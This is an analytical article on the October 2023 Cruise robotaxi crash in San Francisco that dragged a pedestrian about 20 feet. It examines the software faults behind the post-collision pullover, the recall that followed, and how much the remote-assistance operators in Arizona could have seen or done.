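# Remote assistance in the October 2023 Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash

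## Cruise, its remote staff and the sources on the crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian at 5th and Market Streets in downtown San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The woman was crossing against the signal and had paused in the next lane when a Nissan Sentra hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car, which had nobody on board, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour about three seconds after the Nissan did. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again with her underneath. She survived. Mathews (2024) reported in the *Fortune* article *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* that she reached hospital in critical condition and was later discharged.

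Cruise staff in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving. The crash therefore bears on how well remote staff can protect the people around a self-driving car. Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from one January 2024 filing, in which Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. The appendix is a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

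### The company in autumn 2023

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013. General Motors (GM) bought the company in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of it at the time of the crash. According to Mathews, GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, which had grown from a team of 40 engineers to nearly 4,000 employees. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise largely ran independently of GM. Mathews describes a closer relationship, in which GM controlled Cruise's board and senior people from the two companies met regularly.

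Driverless rides in San Francisco began in September 2021. Quinn Emanuel, relying on General Motors' annual report, dates the first paid rides to June 2022, while Mathews dates them to February 2022. The fleet then grew fast. Mathews counts 70 Cruise robotaxis in the city at the end of 2022. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 units of its automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). Cruise derived that number from two years of software release records, so it is not a count of the cars on San Francisco's streets on any one night. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later referred to 950 vehicles.

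Cruise said the October crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Quinn Emanuel took that figure from a Cruise blog post.

Cruise's relations with the city were already poor. Mathews reported that San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about Cruise cars that sat disabled in traffic, blocked transit vehicles, or signalled one way and moved another. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars with no human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to run paid driverless service in the city around the clock, after hearings that *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) calls particularly contentious. The city asked for a rehearing and argued that the commission had ignored hazards to public safety.

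About a week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The California Assembly Transportation Committee later listed the collision among that summer's incidents, along with blocked emergency crews and cars stalled at intersections. The committee explained that the DMV's only formal tool at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit. The department instead negotiated a voluntary 50 percent fleet cut with Cruise, only weeks before the October crash.

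Former Cruise employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews they were not, and that the internal incident database held too many "unwanted public interactions". Another said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles, and that in the early days the company shrank or halted the fleet over even small problems.

### Who stood behind an empty driver's seat

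Cruise's remote operators could look through a driverless car's cameras while it was on the road. They were contractors on hourly pay, working in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles from the cars. According to Mathews, they worked ten-hour shifts, four days a week, in cubicles with three screens each, and the room operated day and night. When a robotaxi got stuck, or its software could not determine how to proceed, an operator suggested a route. Staff in the same room also monitored Cruise vehicles that had human drivers, and alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the steering wheel or began to blink too slowly.

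Koopman states that the car in the crash had no continuous real-time remote supervisor, and each operator served many cars. An operator attended closely to a particular car during an assistance session, which is a single connection between a car and a remote operator, whether or not the operator takes any action. Mathews's statement that these agents "monitored" the fleet can therefore mislead, as can a Cruise job advertisement for remote incident staff in Phoenix that lists monitoring driverless cars as a standard duty.

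Some remote staff had more serious duties than route advice. The Phoenix advertisement was for an "Incident Expert", who would remotely handle collisions, police requests and possible vehicle faults, and speak with passengers and officers after a crash. Cruise opened the post only to contingent workers who had spent more than 180 days in remote assistance or incident work.

Cruise sent "driverless support specialists", also contractors, to recover disabled cars and deal with incidents in person. On 2 October the first of them reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes. A second pair came between 10:00 and 10:30 p.m., with a member of the operations team and one from a safety escalation team.

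An incident response team ranked above them all. Koopman places it in San Francisco, and Mathews also mentions an incident and crisis management team in the Scottsdale building. Its members could page employees anywhere in the country and gather them in a video call and a chat channel. This was necessary because many Cruise employees worked remotely and came to the San Francisco office only a few times a month. Cruise also had a crisis management team for the most serious events. Koopman observes that Quinn Emanuel never explained how the two teams were related. The contractors who saw a crash first worked far from the people who would have to explain it to regulators, and ranked well below them.

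### Remote assistance, minimal risk and the safety case

The Scottsdale operators provided remote assistance, which means giving advice, confirmation or route guidance to a car that continues to drive itself. A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly. Senator Markey's office investigated the use of remote operators and found that they generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration, but supply guidance, approvals or clarifications that the automated driving system then acts on. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise likewise told CNBC its assistants did not steer or control the cars and provided only "wayfinding intel".

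The distinction between assisting and driving accurately describes who holds the controls, but it may not settle questions about safety, because an assistant who wrongly confirms that a way is clear can contribute to a crash without driving. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that many large companies maintain that their assistants have no role in safety because they are not driving. He regards this claim as a way for the industry to escape accountability for removing safety drivers too early.

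Engineers test claims of this kind by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A measure's safety credit is the reduction in risk that the company claims for it in that argument. If a company argues that its cars may move after a collision because a remote operator will look through the cameras first, it is claiming credit for the operator. It then needs evidence that the operator can see enough, soon enough, and can keep the car stopped. If the company claims no credit for the operator, the rest of the design has to be safe enough without one.

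A driverless car also needs a plan for when it should not continue its trip. The industry calls the goal of that plan a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, though the risk in that state is not necessarily minimal. Koopman points out that the engineering document SAE J3016 defines the term as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and disclaims any safety scope.

For Cruise the form of the stop depended on what the car could still do. Exponent reproduced the company's scale of five "degraded states", which ranks malfunctions by the driving ability that remains:

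- In the first state the car needs maintenance but can carry on until the end of the day.
- In the second it can finish its current trip, under tighter limits if need be, and return for repair.
- In the third it can still pull over to a safe place at the roadside.
- In the fourth it slows gradually while steering clear of high-risk spots such as intersections.
- In the fifth it brakes quickly to a stop in its own lane.

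Cruise's cars had a separate set of responses to collisions, two of which matter here. In the pullover maneuver, which Exponent calls an "outermost lane stop", the car moves towards the road edge to reach a minimal risk condition. In the emergency stop, the car stops and stays where it is. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that it had designed the post-collision response to limit safety risks and "other disruption", and that in many cases this meant pulling over out of traffic. A car standing in a live lane can cause a second collision or hold up an ambulance, so pulling over makes sense unless someone is under the car.

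### How the crash came to be known, and where the record is thin

Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The firm's main task was to find out what Cruise had told regulators and whether it had misled them. Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to staff and records. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, several more than once. Much of this material is time-stamped, which makes it strong evidence of who inside Cruise knew what, and at what hour.

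The report is weaker on Cruise's meetings with officials, because the lawyers interviewed no regulators and relied mainly on Cruise's side for their account of each meeting. Where memories conflicted, they relied on the weight of the evidence, especially documents from the time. They could not conclusively establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. They could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether those employees had looked at the photographs in it. They left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations to people with engineering expertise, and they reserved the right to revise their findings. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but disclosed none of those at General Motors, which was also their client.

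The worst gap in the sources on remote assistance is how little they contain from the operators. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the Arizona team on 10 and 12 October and took notes, which quote two operators on what they saw. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after Cruise's mass layoffs of 14 December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the public has only a few of their words, at second hand. The lawyers wrote that the interviews they had missed were not essential to the accuracy of their report. That may be fair for a report about disclosure to regulators, but in their recommendations they called remote operators "a valuable resource" with the first view of any accident, and criticised Cruise for not speaking to them sooner. Mathews found another agent who had been on shift that evening and whom Cruise laid off in November. This agent said that nobody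 at the company had ever got in touch about the crash.

Exponent's task was to investigate the car. Its engineers inspected the vehicle, read its maintenance records, interviewed Cruise staff and went through the recorded sensor data frame by frame in Cruise's own viewing software. They also had access to Cruise's internal root cause analysis. They relied on information from Cruise throughout and said they could not guarantee its accuracy or completeness. They also had limited time and did not evaluate every aspect of the software relevant to the crash. Smith notes that the firm is known for working with defendants. Even so, some of Exponent's conclusions were unfavourable to Cruise, including that an alert human driver would not have driven on after the impact without finding out what had happened.

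The redactions weaken the report more than the choice of firm does. Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on the car, which Smith found pointless and arrogant. More seriously, the published version lacks most of roughly seven pages in the chapter on the car's response after the collision. It still gives speeds, times and conclusions but omits much of the reasoning that connects them.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines, one of people's actions by Quinn Emanuel's lawyers and one of the car's by Exponent's engineers. The merged timeline shows that the operators connected partway through the pullover. He worked from the published text, so he could not fill the gaps left by redactions and missing interviews. Some of his conclusions are also stronger than his evidence supports. He writes that the remote team seemed to know of the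 dragging "essentially immediately", but he bases this on the same interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify.

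## Why the car pulled over after hitting the pedestrian

The car's software selected the pullover, which lasted about seven seconds, without human input and before any operator connected. Exponent found no sensor, actuator or computer failure, and no software fault, that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise's workshop had handled a calibration request from the right front camera that morning, and tests afterwards confirmed that the problem was fixed. The car still drove on with a woman underneath it. Koopman classifies this as a case of "functional insufficiencies", an engineering term for cases in which the parts work as specified but the design cannot handle the situation.

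### From the impact to the final stop

Exponent timed each event from the moment the car's front bumper touched the pedestrian.

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 s | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane. The car is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
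| −0.25 s | The software sends its first braking and steering commands. The car is doing 19.1 mph. |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her, which sets off the anti-lock brakes. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again. |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips and traction control cuts in. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels puts the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop. |
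| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet beyond its first stopping point. |

The car reached 7.7 mph during the pullover but can have held that speed only briefly, because it covered 20 feet in seven seconds, an average of about 2 mph. Exponent attributed the wheel slip at 3.8 seconds to the pedestrian "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle".

The car had first stopped in the right-hand lane, with its bumper ahead of the Nissan on its left. The only lane to the car's right was a bike lane behind a row of flexible posts.

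### How the software chose a pullover

The software responsible, which Cruise called the collision detection subsystem, had to detect a collision and then choose the car's response. It combined several streams of sensor data and registered a collision when they crossed a threshold that varied with circumstances. In this crash, it correctly detected the contact.

The software then had to assign an object type. The rest of the automated driving system distinguished pedestrians, cars and other things in some detail, but this software used only two categories for collisions. The first was motor vehicles and other large objects, and the second was small objects and vulnerable road users, meaning people on the road who are not inside a vehicle. The software put anything it could not identify in the second category.

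The software had largely lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of what the car did after hitting her. The software had classified her correctly for more than half a minute, starting when she was on the pavement well before the junction. The classification became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact, and the last correct one came 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. A steady classification would have put her in the same category as an unidentified object, so the car would still have pulled over.

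That finding means the classifier was not to blame, but it reflects poorly on the design. The software responded as it would have to a known collision with a person, and its rules still allowed the car to move. Koopman considers it a poor approach to safety to let a car move by itself after hitting something its software treats as a possible person.

The subsystem next estimated whether the impact was on the front, rear, left or right of the car. It used the object's track, the running estimate of its position, from just before the contact. This tracking depended on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the lidar sensors had almost no view of the pedestrian at that moment. She was low on the ground and very close, in an area that, as Koopman notes, the car's body hid from the sensors. Only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the neighbouring lane. The lidar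 did not detect her consistently enough to keep the track accurate, and the track put her beside the car when she was in front of it. The subsystem therefore recorded a side impact.

Other software in the same car had correctly located the obstacle. A quarter of a second before the impact, the car began to brake because it detected "occupied space" directly ahead, though it could not reliably identify what was there. But it then recorded a collision at its side. Exponent's published text does not explain why the collision subsystem did not use the detection that had triggered the brakes.

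The car used the impact location to rank the collision's severity, and that ranking determined how it would stop. Cruise graded collisions by how likely they were to injure someone. It modelled the grades on a medical injury scale but reversed the numbering, so lower numbers meant greater danger. The car mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, which ranked as less severe in these circumstances, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent called this mistake the root cause of the second movement. Cruise redacted all three tables in this part of the report, so outsiders cannot check the exact threshold between the two responses.

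Cruise's internal notes from the next morning point to the same sequence. Matthew Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, was preparing to explain the movement to NHTSA. The notes, which Luu, a software engineer, reproduces in his summary of the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, give Wood's explanation as "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover." Quinn Emanuel took this to mean that Cruise's remote assistance staff had labelled the collision minor, and Koopman repeats that reading. But the word "detected" fits the car's automatic ranking much better, and the car was moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact, too soon for the remote staff's description of the collision to have set off the pullover.

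After the impact, there was more evidence that the pedestrian was under the car. The front wheel had ridden over something, and the wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Nothing in the published findings suggests that such a detection could have cancelled a pullover once it had begun.

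Koopman also notes that the software was tracking a pedestrian a few feet away when another car hit her, and that it then lost track of her. A person in that position is very likely still close by, but the software proceeded as if she were gone. He argues that this history alone should have kept the car stopped until a remote operator approved any further movement.

### The mislabelled lane edge

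Although the pullover maneuver was the wrong choice, it did not require the car to move. The maneuver requires a car to end up in the outermost lane, and Exponent found that the car already met this requirement where it stood.

The software did not accept the spot because its semantic map, a stored map that labels lanes, edges and other road features, had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. It then sent the car forward to look for an acceptable place. Exponent called the map error a contributing factor.

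On this account, the dragging required two independent errors. The car would have made an emergency stop if the subsystem had located the impact correctly, and it would apparently have satisfied the pullover rule without moving if the map had been right. It is reasonable to call the mistaken side-impact classification the root cause, because it led to a response that allowed the car to move. But given that response, a clerical mistake about the edge of a lane was enough to send the car forward immediately after it had hit what its own rules treated as a possible person. Koopman objects that mapping errors are inevitable, so a car that moves by itself after a collision has to be safe despite them.

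### What ended the dragging

The software never recognised that a person was under the car. The car stopped because her body interfered with its wheels.

The wheel slip at 3.8 seconds was not enough to stop the car. Koopman estimates from Exponent's graph of wheel speeds that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, far faster than the car was travelling. Traction control, which limits wheelspin, activated, but the car continued to pull over. Meanwhile, the left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the other three. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference was large enough to put the car into a degraded state, which required it to stop.

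*Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (The Autopian, 2024) quotes Quinn Emanuel's account of the diagnosis. The software concluded that a wheel speed sensor had failed, but the left rear wheel was on top of the pedestrian's leg. The lawyers wrote that the wheel was "spinning" there, but readers of the article pointed out that the Chevrolet Bolt, on which Cruise built the car, has front-wheel drive. Her leg may therefore have been holding the wheel back. Exponent described an "accumulated offset" in the wheel's rotation, which could mean that the wheel was either spinning or held back.

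The car took another three seconds to come to rest, although Exponent called the stop "immediate". Koopman infers that the car had entered the degraded state in which it slows gradually, rather than the one in which it brakes quickly in its lane. The stopping times support this inference. After the impact, the car had stopped from 18.6 mph in 1.78 seconds, but this time it took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, so on average it braked no more than about a quarter as hard.

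Without the mismatch, the car could have kept moving much farther. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a place to stop. At a meeting on the afternoon of 3 October, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

Koopman counts the degraded state among the things that went right, and it did limit the harm. A monitor that stops the car when it detects a mismatch between the wheels is useful even if it misidentifies the cause. But it helped the trapped pedestrian only by luck, because it depended on her leg being under a wheel. A person caught between the wheels might not have produced a mismatch.

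### Whether the car could have avoided hitting her

People who have studied the crash disagree more about the first impact than about the dragging. When Cruise released the two reports, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent had concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

Exponent's engineers calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brake system, the last moment at which braking could have prevented any contact was 0.78 seconds before impact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, when the car was doing 18.4 mph. The software did not send a braking command for another half a second, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Cruise's statement in its recall filing that the car "braked aggressively" therefore mainly describes the braking after contact. Exponent accepted that braking during that half-second might have made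 the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

Koopman concludes from the same calculation that stopping in time was physically possible. He is right, but if the car had waited until she landed, it would have had to respond with no delay. His argument about the preceding seconds is stronger. He reads Exponent's speed graph as showing that the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking through the crosswalk ahead of it. The software had predicted that she would be out of the car's lane by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, or take other action as necessary, to protect that person.

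At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths that the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, but it did not account for what would follow if the two collided. Exponent conceded that this omission contributed to the crash.

Exponent still maintained that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so braking at that moment would have begun about two seconds before the last point at which it could have prevented the collision.

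Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Adding these times slightly overstates the difficulty, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Given the 0.78-second figure, a driver who began braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped short of her. That is the fast end of Exponent's range, so most drivers already travelling at that speed would have hit her. Koopman replies that the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so human reaction time is a convenient standard to fall back on.

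The evidence does not support Cruise's word "unavoidably". A system that braked for a pedestrian stranded in traffic, or for one whom a car had just hit, would have had time to stop. Exponent's calculations cannot show whether it was reasonable to expect a company to have built such a system by 2023.

### The recall

The recall that followed dealt only with the car's behaviour after an impact. Cruise submitted its report to NHTSA on 2 November 2023, and the official version, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), is dated 7 November.

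Cruise recalled its collision detection subsystem, which it said could, in certain circumstances, make a car try to pull over when it should stay still. Cruise said this could happen when a car hit someone who was already low on the ground ahead of it. The company acknowledged that its software had mistaken the October impact for a "lateral collision". It wrote that the car had ended up "pulling the individual forward", and did not use the word "dragging".

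Cruise estimated that all 950 recalled units had the defect. It reported that the affected software had been in production since 26 October 2021. Cruise mentioned only a higher risk of injury, but NHTSA added in its acknowledgement of the recall that the extra movement could cause another crash.

In the November 2 submission, Cruise also estimated how often the problem might recur. It spent about three weeks reviewing historical driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable situations. On October 26 it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise gave this finding, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve public trust as its reasons for pausing the whole driverless fleet that day.

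Cruise's estimate spans a wide range, and the company published neither the data nor the simulations behind it. Its record was one such collision in a little over five million miles. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision over five million miles would be roughly 40 percent. At one in 100 million miles, it would be about 5 percent. A single collision is not enough to establish the rate, but it fits the worse end of Cruise's estimate better.

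On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could produce a rapid software change to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineering term for a situation at the far limit of what a system will encounter. The Autopian objected that drivers hit pedestrians every day, and that rarity is no excuse for a car that will drive with someone trapped beneath it. Cruise later estimated that such collisions are rare, but they are still a serious matter for a company that plans to multiply its fleet, because their expected number rises with every mile driven.

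Cruise's remedy was an over-the-air update to the collision detection subsystem. By the time of the filing, it had installed the update in its human-supervised test cars, and it promised to update the driverless fleet before resuming service. Cruise stated that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October.

Cruise's claim about the update covers only this one collision, and Cruise gave no test results to support it. It did not explain whether the update made the subsystem better at locating an impact, or stopped cars from moving after any contact with a possible pedestrian. The second change would protect people in many more situations, because it would not depend on how well the sensors could detect someone lying against the bumper. The recall report also does not mention the mislabelled lane edge. With the correct label, the car would apparently have stayed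 where it was even without the update.

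## What the remote operators saw and whether they could have stopped the car

No operator could have prevented the car from moving again after the impact, because it did so 1.83 seconds later and the first pictures probably took longer than that to reach Arizona. An operator might still have shortened the seven seconds of dragging that followed, but only if they understood the scene almost at once and had a command that would stop a moving car. The evidence on both points is poor, and people have misread some of it.

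### What reached Arizona, and when

The car sent its first recording within seconds of the collision. Luu describes it as a low-resolution, four-pane clip with sound, covering the three seconds immediately after the collision. Koopman says it contained only the collision. If Luu is right, the clip included the car's brief stop and the start of the pullover, so it could not have been complete until the car had been moving again for more than a second. That agrees with Mathews's report that the car had already begun to pull over when the clip appeared on the agents' screens.

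A second recording, a silent 14-second clip with nine panes and a better picture, followed at about 9:32 p.m. It showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the Cruise car's path, but not the pullover. According to Mathews, some people in the control room received this clip over Slack or watched it on a colleague's screen. One agent went for a walk afterwards because it was "hard to watch". Anyone who knew the crash only from this clip would have had no reason to think the car had moved again.

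The operators also had a live video and audio link, and its timing matters most. In Koopman's timeline, the link was open "within 5 sec" of the impact. He cites two pages of the Quinn Emanuel report for this. One page has notes from interviews with the operators, which give no times. Most of the other page is a list of answers Cruise staff drafted before meeting the DMV on 3 October. The figure therefore seems to come from Cruise's talking points on the morning after the crash rather than a connection log. It is also an upper limit, so the link may have opened sooner.

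Cruise's own people described the connection in several ways:

- At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matthew Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote to colleagues about the first assistance session. In it, he said, the car stood almost beside the Nissan and then drove on for one or two car lengths.
- At 6:25 a.m. Gil West, the chief operating officer, told other senior leaders that the car had moved that far "before RA connection". RA was Cruise's abbreviation for remote assistance.
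- On 16 October DMV officials asked whether remote assistance was connected when the car moved forward. Cruise answered yes.

These statements conflict less than they appear to. The stored record of a session may include the clip the car sent before anyone was watching live, which would explain how Wood could see a stop that lasted less than a tenth of a second. West was repeating what he had heard in a meeting, and he was right that the car moved off before anyone connected. Cruise's "yes" to the DMV can be true only of the later part of the movement. Koopman's account, in which the operators connected partway through the pullover, fits all three reasonably well.

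On the best reading of the evidence, the car connected to remote assistance before it came to rest. The DMV had earlier got this order wrong. At a meeting on 13 October, one of its officials wanted Cruise to confirm that the car had stayed stopped until it connected to remote assistance and first responders arrived.

### What two operators remembered

When a Cruise employee interviewed the Arizona team on 10 and 12 October, one operator described seeing "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". A second had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

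The second statement is easy to believe. The car's data confirm the pullover, and somebody who joined after it had begun would probably say "already".

The first is harder to explain. In Exponent's reconstruction, the woman rolled over the hood and roof of the Nissan, landed face down on the road, and was still there when the Cruise car's bumper reached her. Koopman accepts the operator's version and concludes that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran over her. Alternatively, the operator may have confused the two cars. The 14-second clip shows the Nissan's impact, and staff had been passing it around the control room on the night of the crash. This is conjecture, but a person could make that mistake when recalling the crash more than a week later.

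The bumps matter more, because they could have been the sound of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers give two versions of this evidence. In their account of the evening, they quote the operator without saying when the bumps occurred. In their recommendations, they write that both operators described the car moving after the impact, and that one could "see and hear bumps" as it moved. If the first version is right, the operator may have heard the front wheel ride over the woman a quarter of a second after the impact, which the three-second clip could have picked up. If the second is right, the operator heard the dragging as it happened. Cruise's interviewer wrote down too few words to show which is right. The lawyers could not ask the two operators, who gave no interview and had by then been laid off by Cruise.

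In the same footnote as the operators' statements, Quinn Emanuel also warned that some information "has not been verified and appears contrary to the weight of the evidence". Mathews applies this warning to two other interviewees, who said staff had discussed the car's second movement that night or early the next morning. That is the better reading, because the warning directly follows their claim. Exponent had also established that the car pulled over, so an operator who remembered seeing it do so would hardly be contradicting the evidence.

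Neither operator is on record as having seen a woman under the moving car.

### How visible the dragging was

In an email on the morning of 3 October, NHTSA asked whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped, or where she was on the ground. At the meeting that followed, an NHTSA official asked whether remote assistance could detect a trapped pedestrian, and then whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes to both questions.

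His second answer was too generous, since the software never recognised that she was under the car. His first answer, about what an operator could have noticed, may be true, but Wood's own experience suggests that noticing was not easy. Wood had worked out that morning that the car had dragged her, using the remote assistance centre's data, which included a computer-generated view of the car's direction and path. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, Wood replied "I believe so".

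The reactions of people who later watched the whole event help show how easy the dragging was to notice. The most complete recording, which Quinn Emanuel calls the Full Video, lasts 45 seconds and has nine camera views, one of which shows the dragging. Two Cruise employees first saw it on the afternoon of 3 October, when it played without interruption at a meeting with city officials. Both were startled that the car moved again. One called the movement "very obvious" but did not recall seeing the dragging. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president who had watched the recording that morning over a faulty connection, also noticed the movement but missed the dragging. The city officials did work out that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, in a meeting where Wood played the recording up to six times.

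What the operators could see also depended on which camera views they had. The video that Wood assembled for the DMV's meeting on 13 October had six views but lacked the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. The pedestrian's legs were visible from only one side angle. The operators' first clip had four views, and if an operator didn't have the left side camera, they might not have seen her legs.

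The operators therefore had a worse picture than most of the people who later failed to notice the dragging, and they had no time to replay it. Their one advantage was sound, because the 14-second clip and the Full Video are both silent, and the engineers and executives who studied them could not have heard any bumps.

### The "minor collision"

Quinn Emanuel's report gives the impression that a remote operator told the car the collision was minor and that the car pulled over for that reason. It does so because the lawyers took the "minor collision" in Wood's planned answer to NHTSA to be remote assistance's description. If events had happened that way, the remote staff would share responsibility for the dragging.

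The notes of that answer, as Luu reproduces them, do not mention remote assistance. The line after Wood's explanation advises Cruise to refer to a collision detection and avoid the word "minor". The talking point the team then drafted begins with the impact triggering a collision detection, and does not mention an operator either. Cruise never gave NHTSA this answer, and somebody later marked it "[Not discussed]".

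In the account Cruise gave the DMV on 16 October, the operators played no part until after the car's final stop. DMV officials asked whether the car had decided to move forward on its own, and Cruise said yes. According to Cruise's internal notes of the meeting, the car detected a collision, which triggered a pullover, and a second automatic response then brought it to its final stop. An operator gave input "after this stop", confirming the collision and dealing with first responders.

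The timings support what Cruise told the DMV, since the car moved off before an operator could have answered, and probably before the first clip was complete. West's message that morning is also consistent with an automatic ranking, because he placed both the "low collision" and the car "looking for pull over" before any remote connection.

The lawyers may have misread a terse note. Another possible source of confusion is that Cruise's incident response team rated the crash "Sev-1", its grade for minor collisions, at 9:49 p.m. People did judge the crash to be minor, then, but twenty minutes after the car had stopped. An operator may also have entered a severity when confirming the collision. Neither rating could have caused the pullover.

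One reason for caution is that Cruise had an interest in both versions. By 16 October, DMV officials were already accusing the company of misleading them, and the account it gave them came from its own staff. But that account made Cruise's car look bad, because it meant the car had made the worst decision of the night without any help.

### How much time an operator had

A rough calculation can only illustrate how much an operator could have achieved in the best case, because nobody has established when the link opened or how quickly a command could reach the car.

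Exponent used response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for drivers who expect a hazard and 2 to 3 seconds for drivers surprised by one at night. If the link opened 5 seconds after the impact, the earliest command would have come at 6.1 to 8 seconds. The car had already begun to stop on its own at 5.8 seconds because of the mismatch between its wheels.

An operator could still have helped a little, because the car braked gently on its own and did not stop until 8.8 seconds after the impact. If it had braked as hard as it did after the impact, it would have stopped from 7.7 mph, its top speed in the pullover, in about three-quarters of a second. The table assumes that an operator's command would have reached the car with no delay and made it brake that hard. Times in the table are in seconds after the impact.

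| Link opens | Operator | Earliest command | Car at rest | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expects a hazard | 4.1–4.6 | 4.8–5.3 | 3.5–4.0 |
| 3 | Does not expect one | 5–6 | 5.7–6.7 | 2.1–3.1 |
| 5 | Expects a hazard | 6.1–6.6 | 6.8–7.3 | 1.5–2.0 |
| 5 | Does not expect one | 7–8 | 7.7–8.7 | 0.1–1.1 |

The car averaged about 2 mph, or roughly three feet per second, while it dragged the pedestrian. A command from an operator might have spared her about 12 of the 20 feet in the best case and almost none in the worst. These distances are less precise than the times because the car's speed varied widely.

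The true figures would almost certainly have been worse than those in the table. Video takes time to reach Arizona and a command takes time to return, and both delays must be subtracted from the times in the last column. Senator Markey's office asked seven other companies about this delay in February 2026, but their answers don't show how long it was on Cruise's link in 2023. An operator who watched the whole three-second clip before acting would have lost another three seconds.

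Driver response times are also too short for a remote operator. A driver who brakes for a hazard has already been watching the road, while an operator who joins partway through has to work out where the car is and what has just happened before deciding what to do. A collision alert would help, and is the best argument for using driver response times. But Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many collisions, so an operator who saw this car pulling over had little reason to think anything was wrong. To intervene, the operator had to realise that somebody was underneath the car, which several people later failed to notice when they watched the Full Video.

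### Whether operators had a stop command

All of this assumes that an operator could order a moving car to stop, and there is no good evidence that Cruise's operators could. Cruise said publicly that its operators did not steer or control the cars, but a company might say that and still give its staff a stop button.

West wrote in his message that the car was looking for a place to pull over "before e-stop hit". The phrase more probably refers to the car's own stop after the wheel mismatch than to a person pressing something, because West placed the whole movement before the remote connection, and Cruise later told the DMV that an automatic response had stopped the car.

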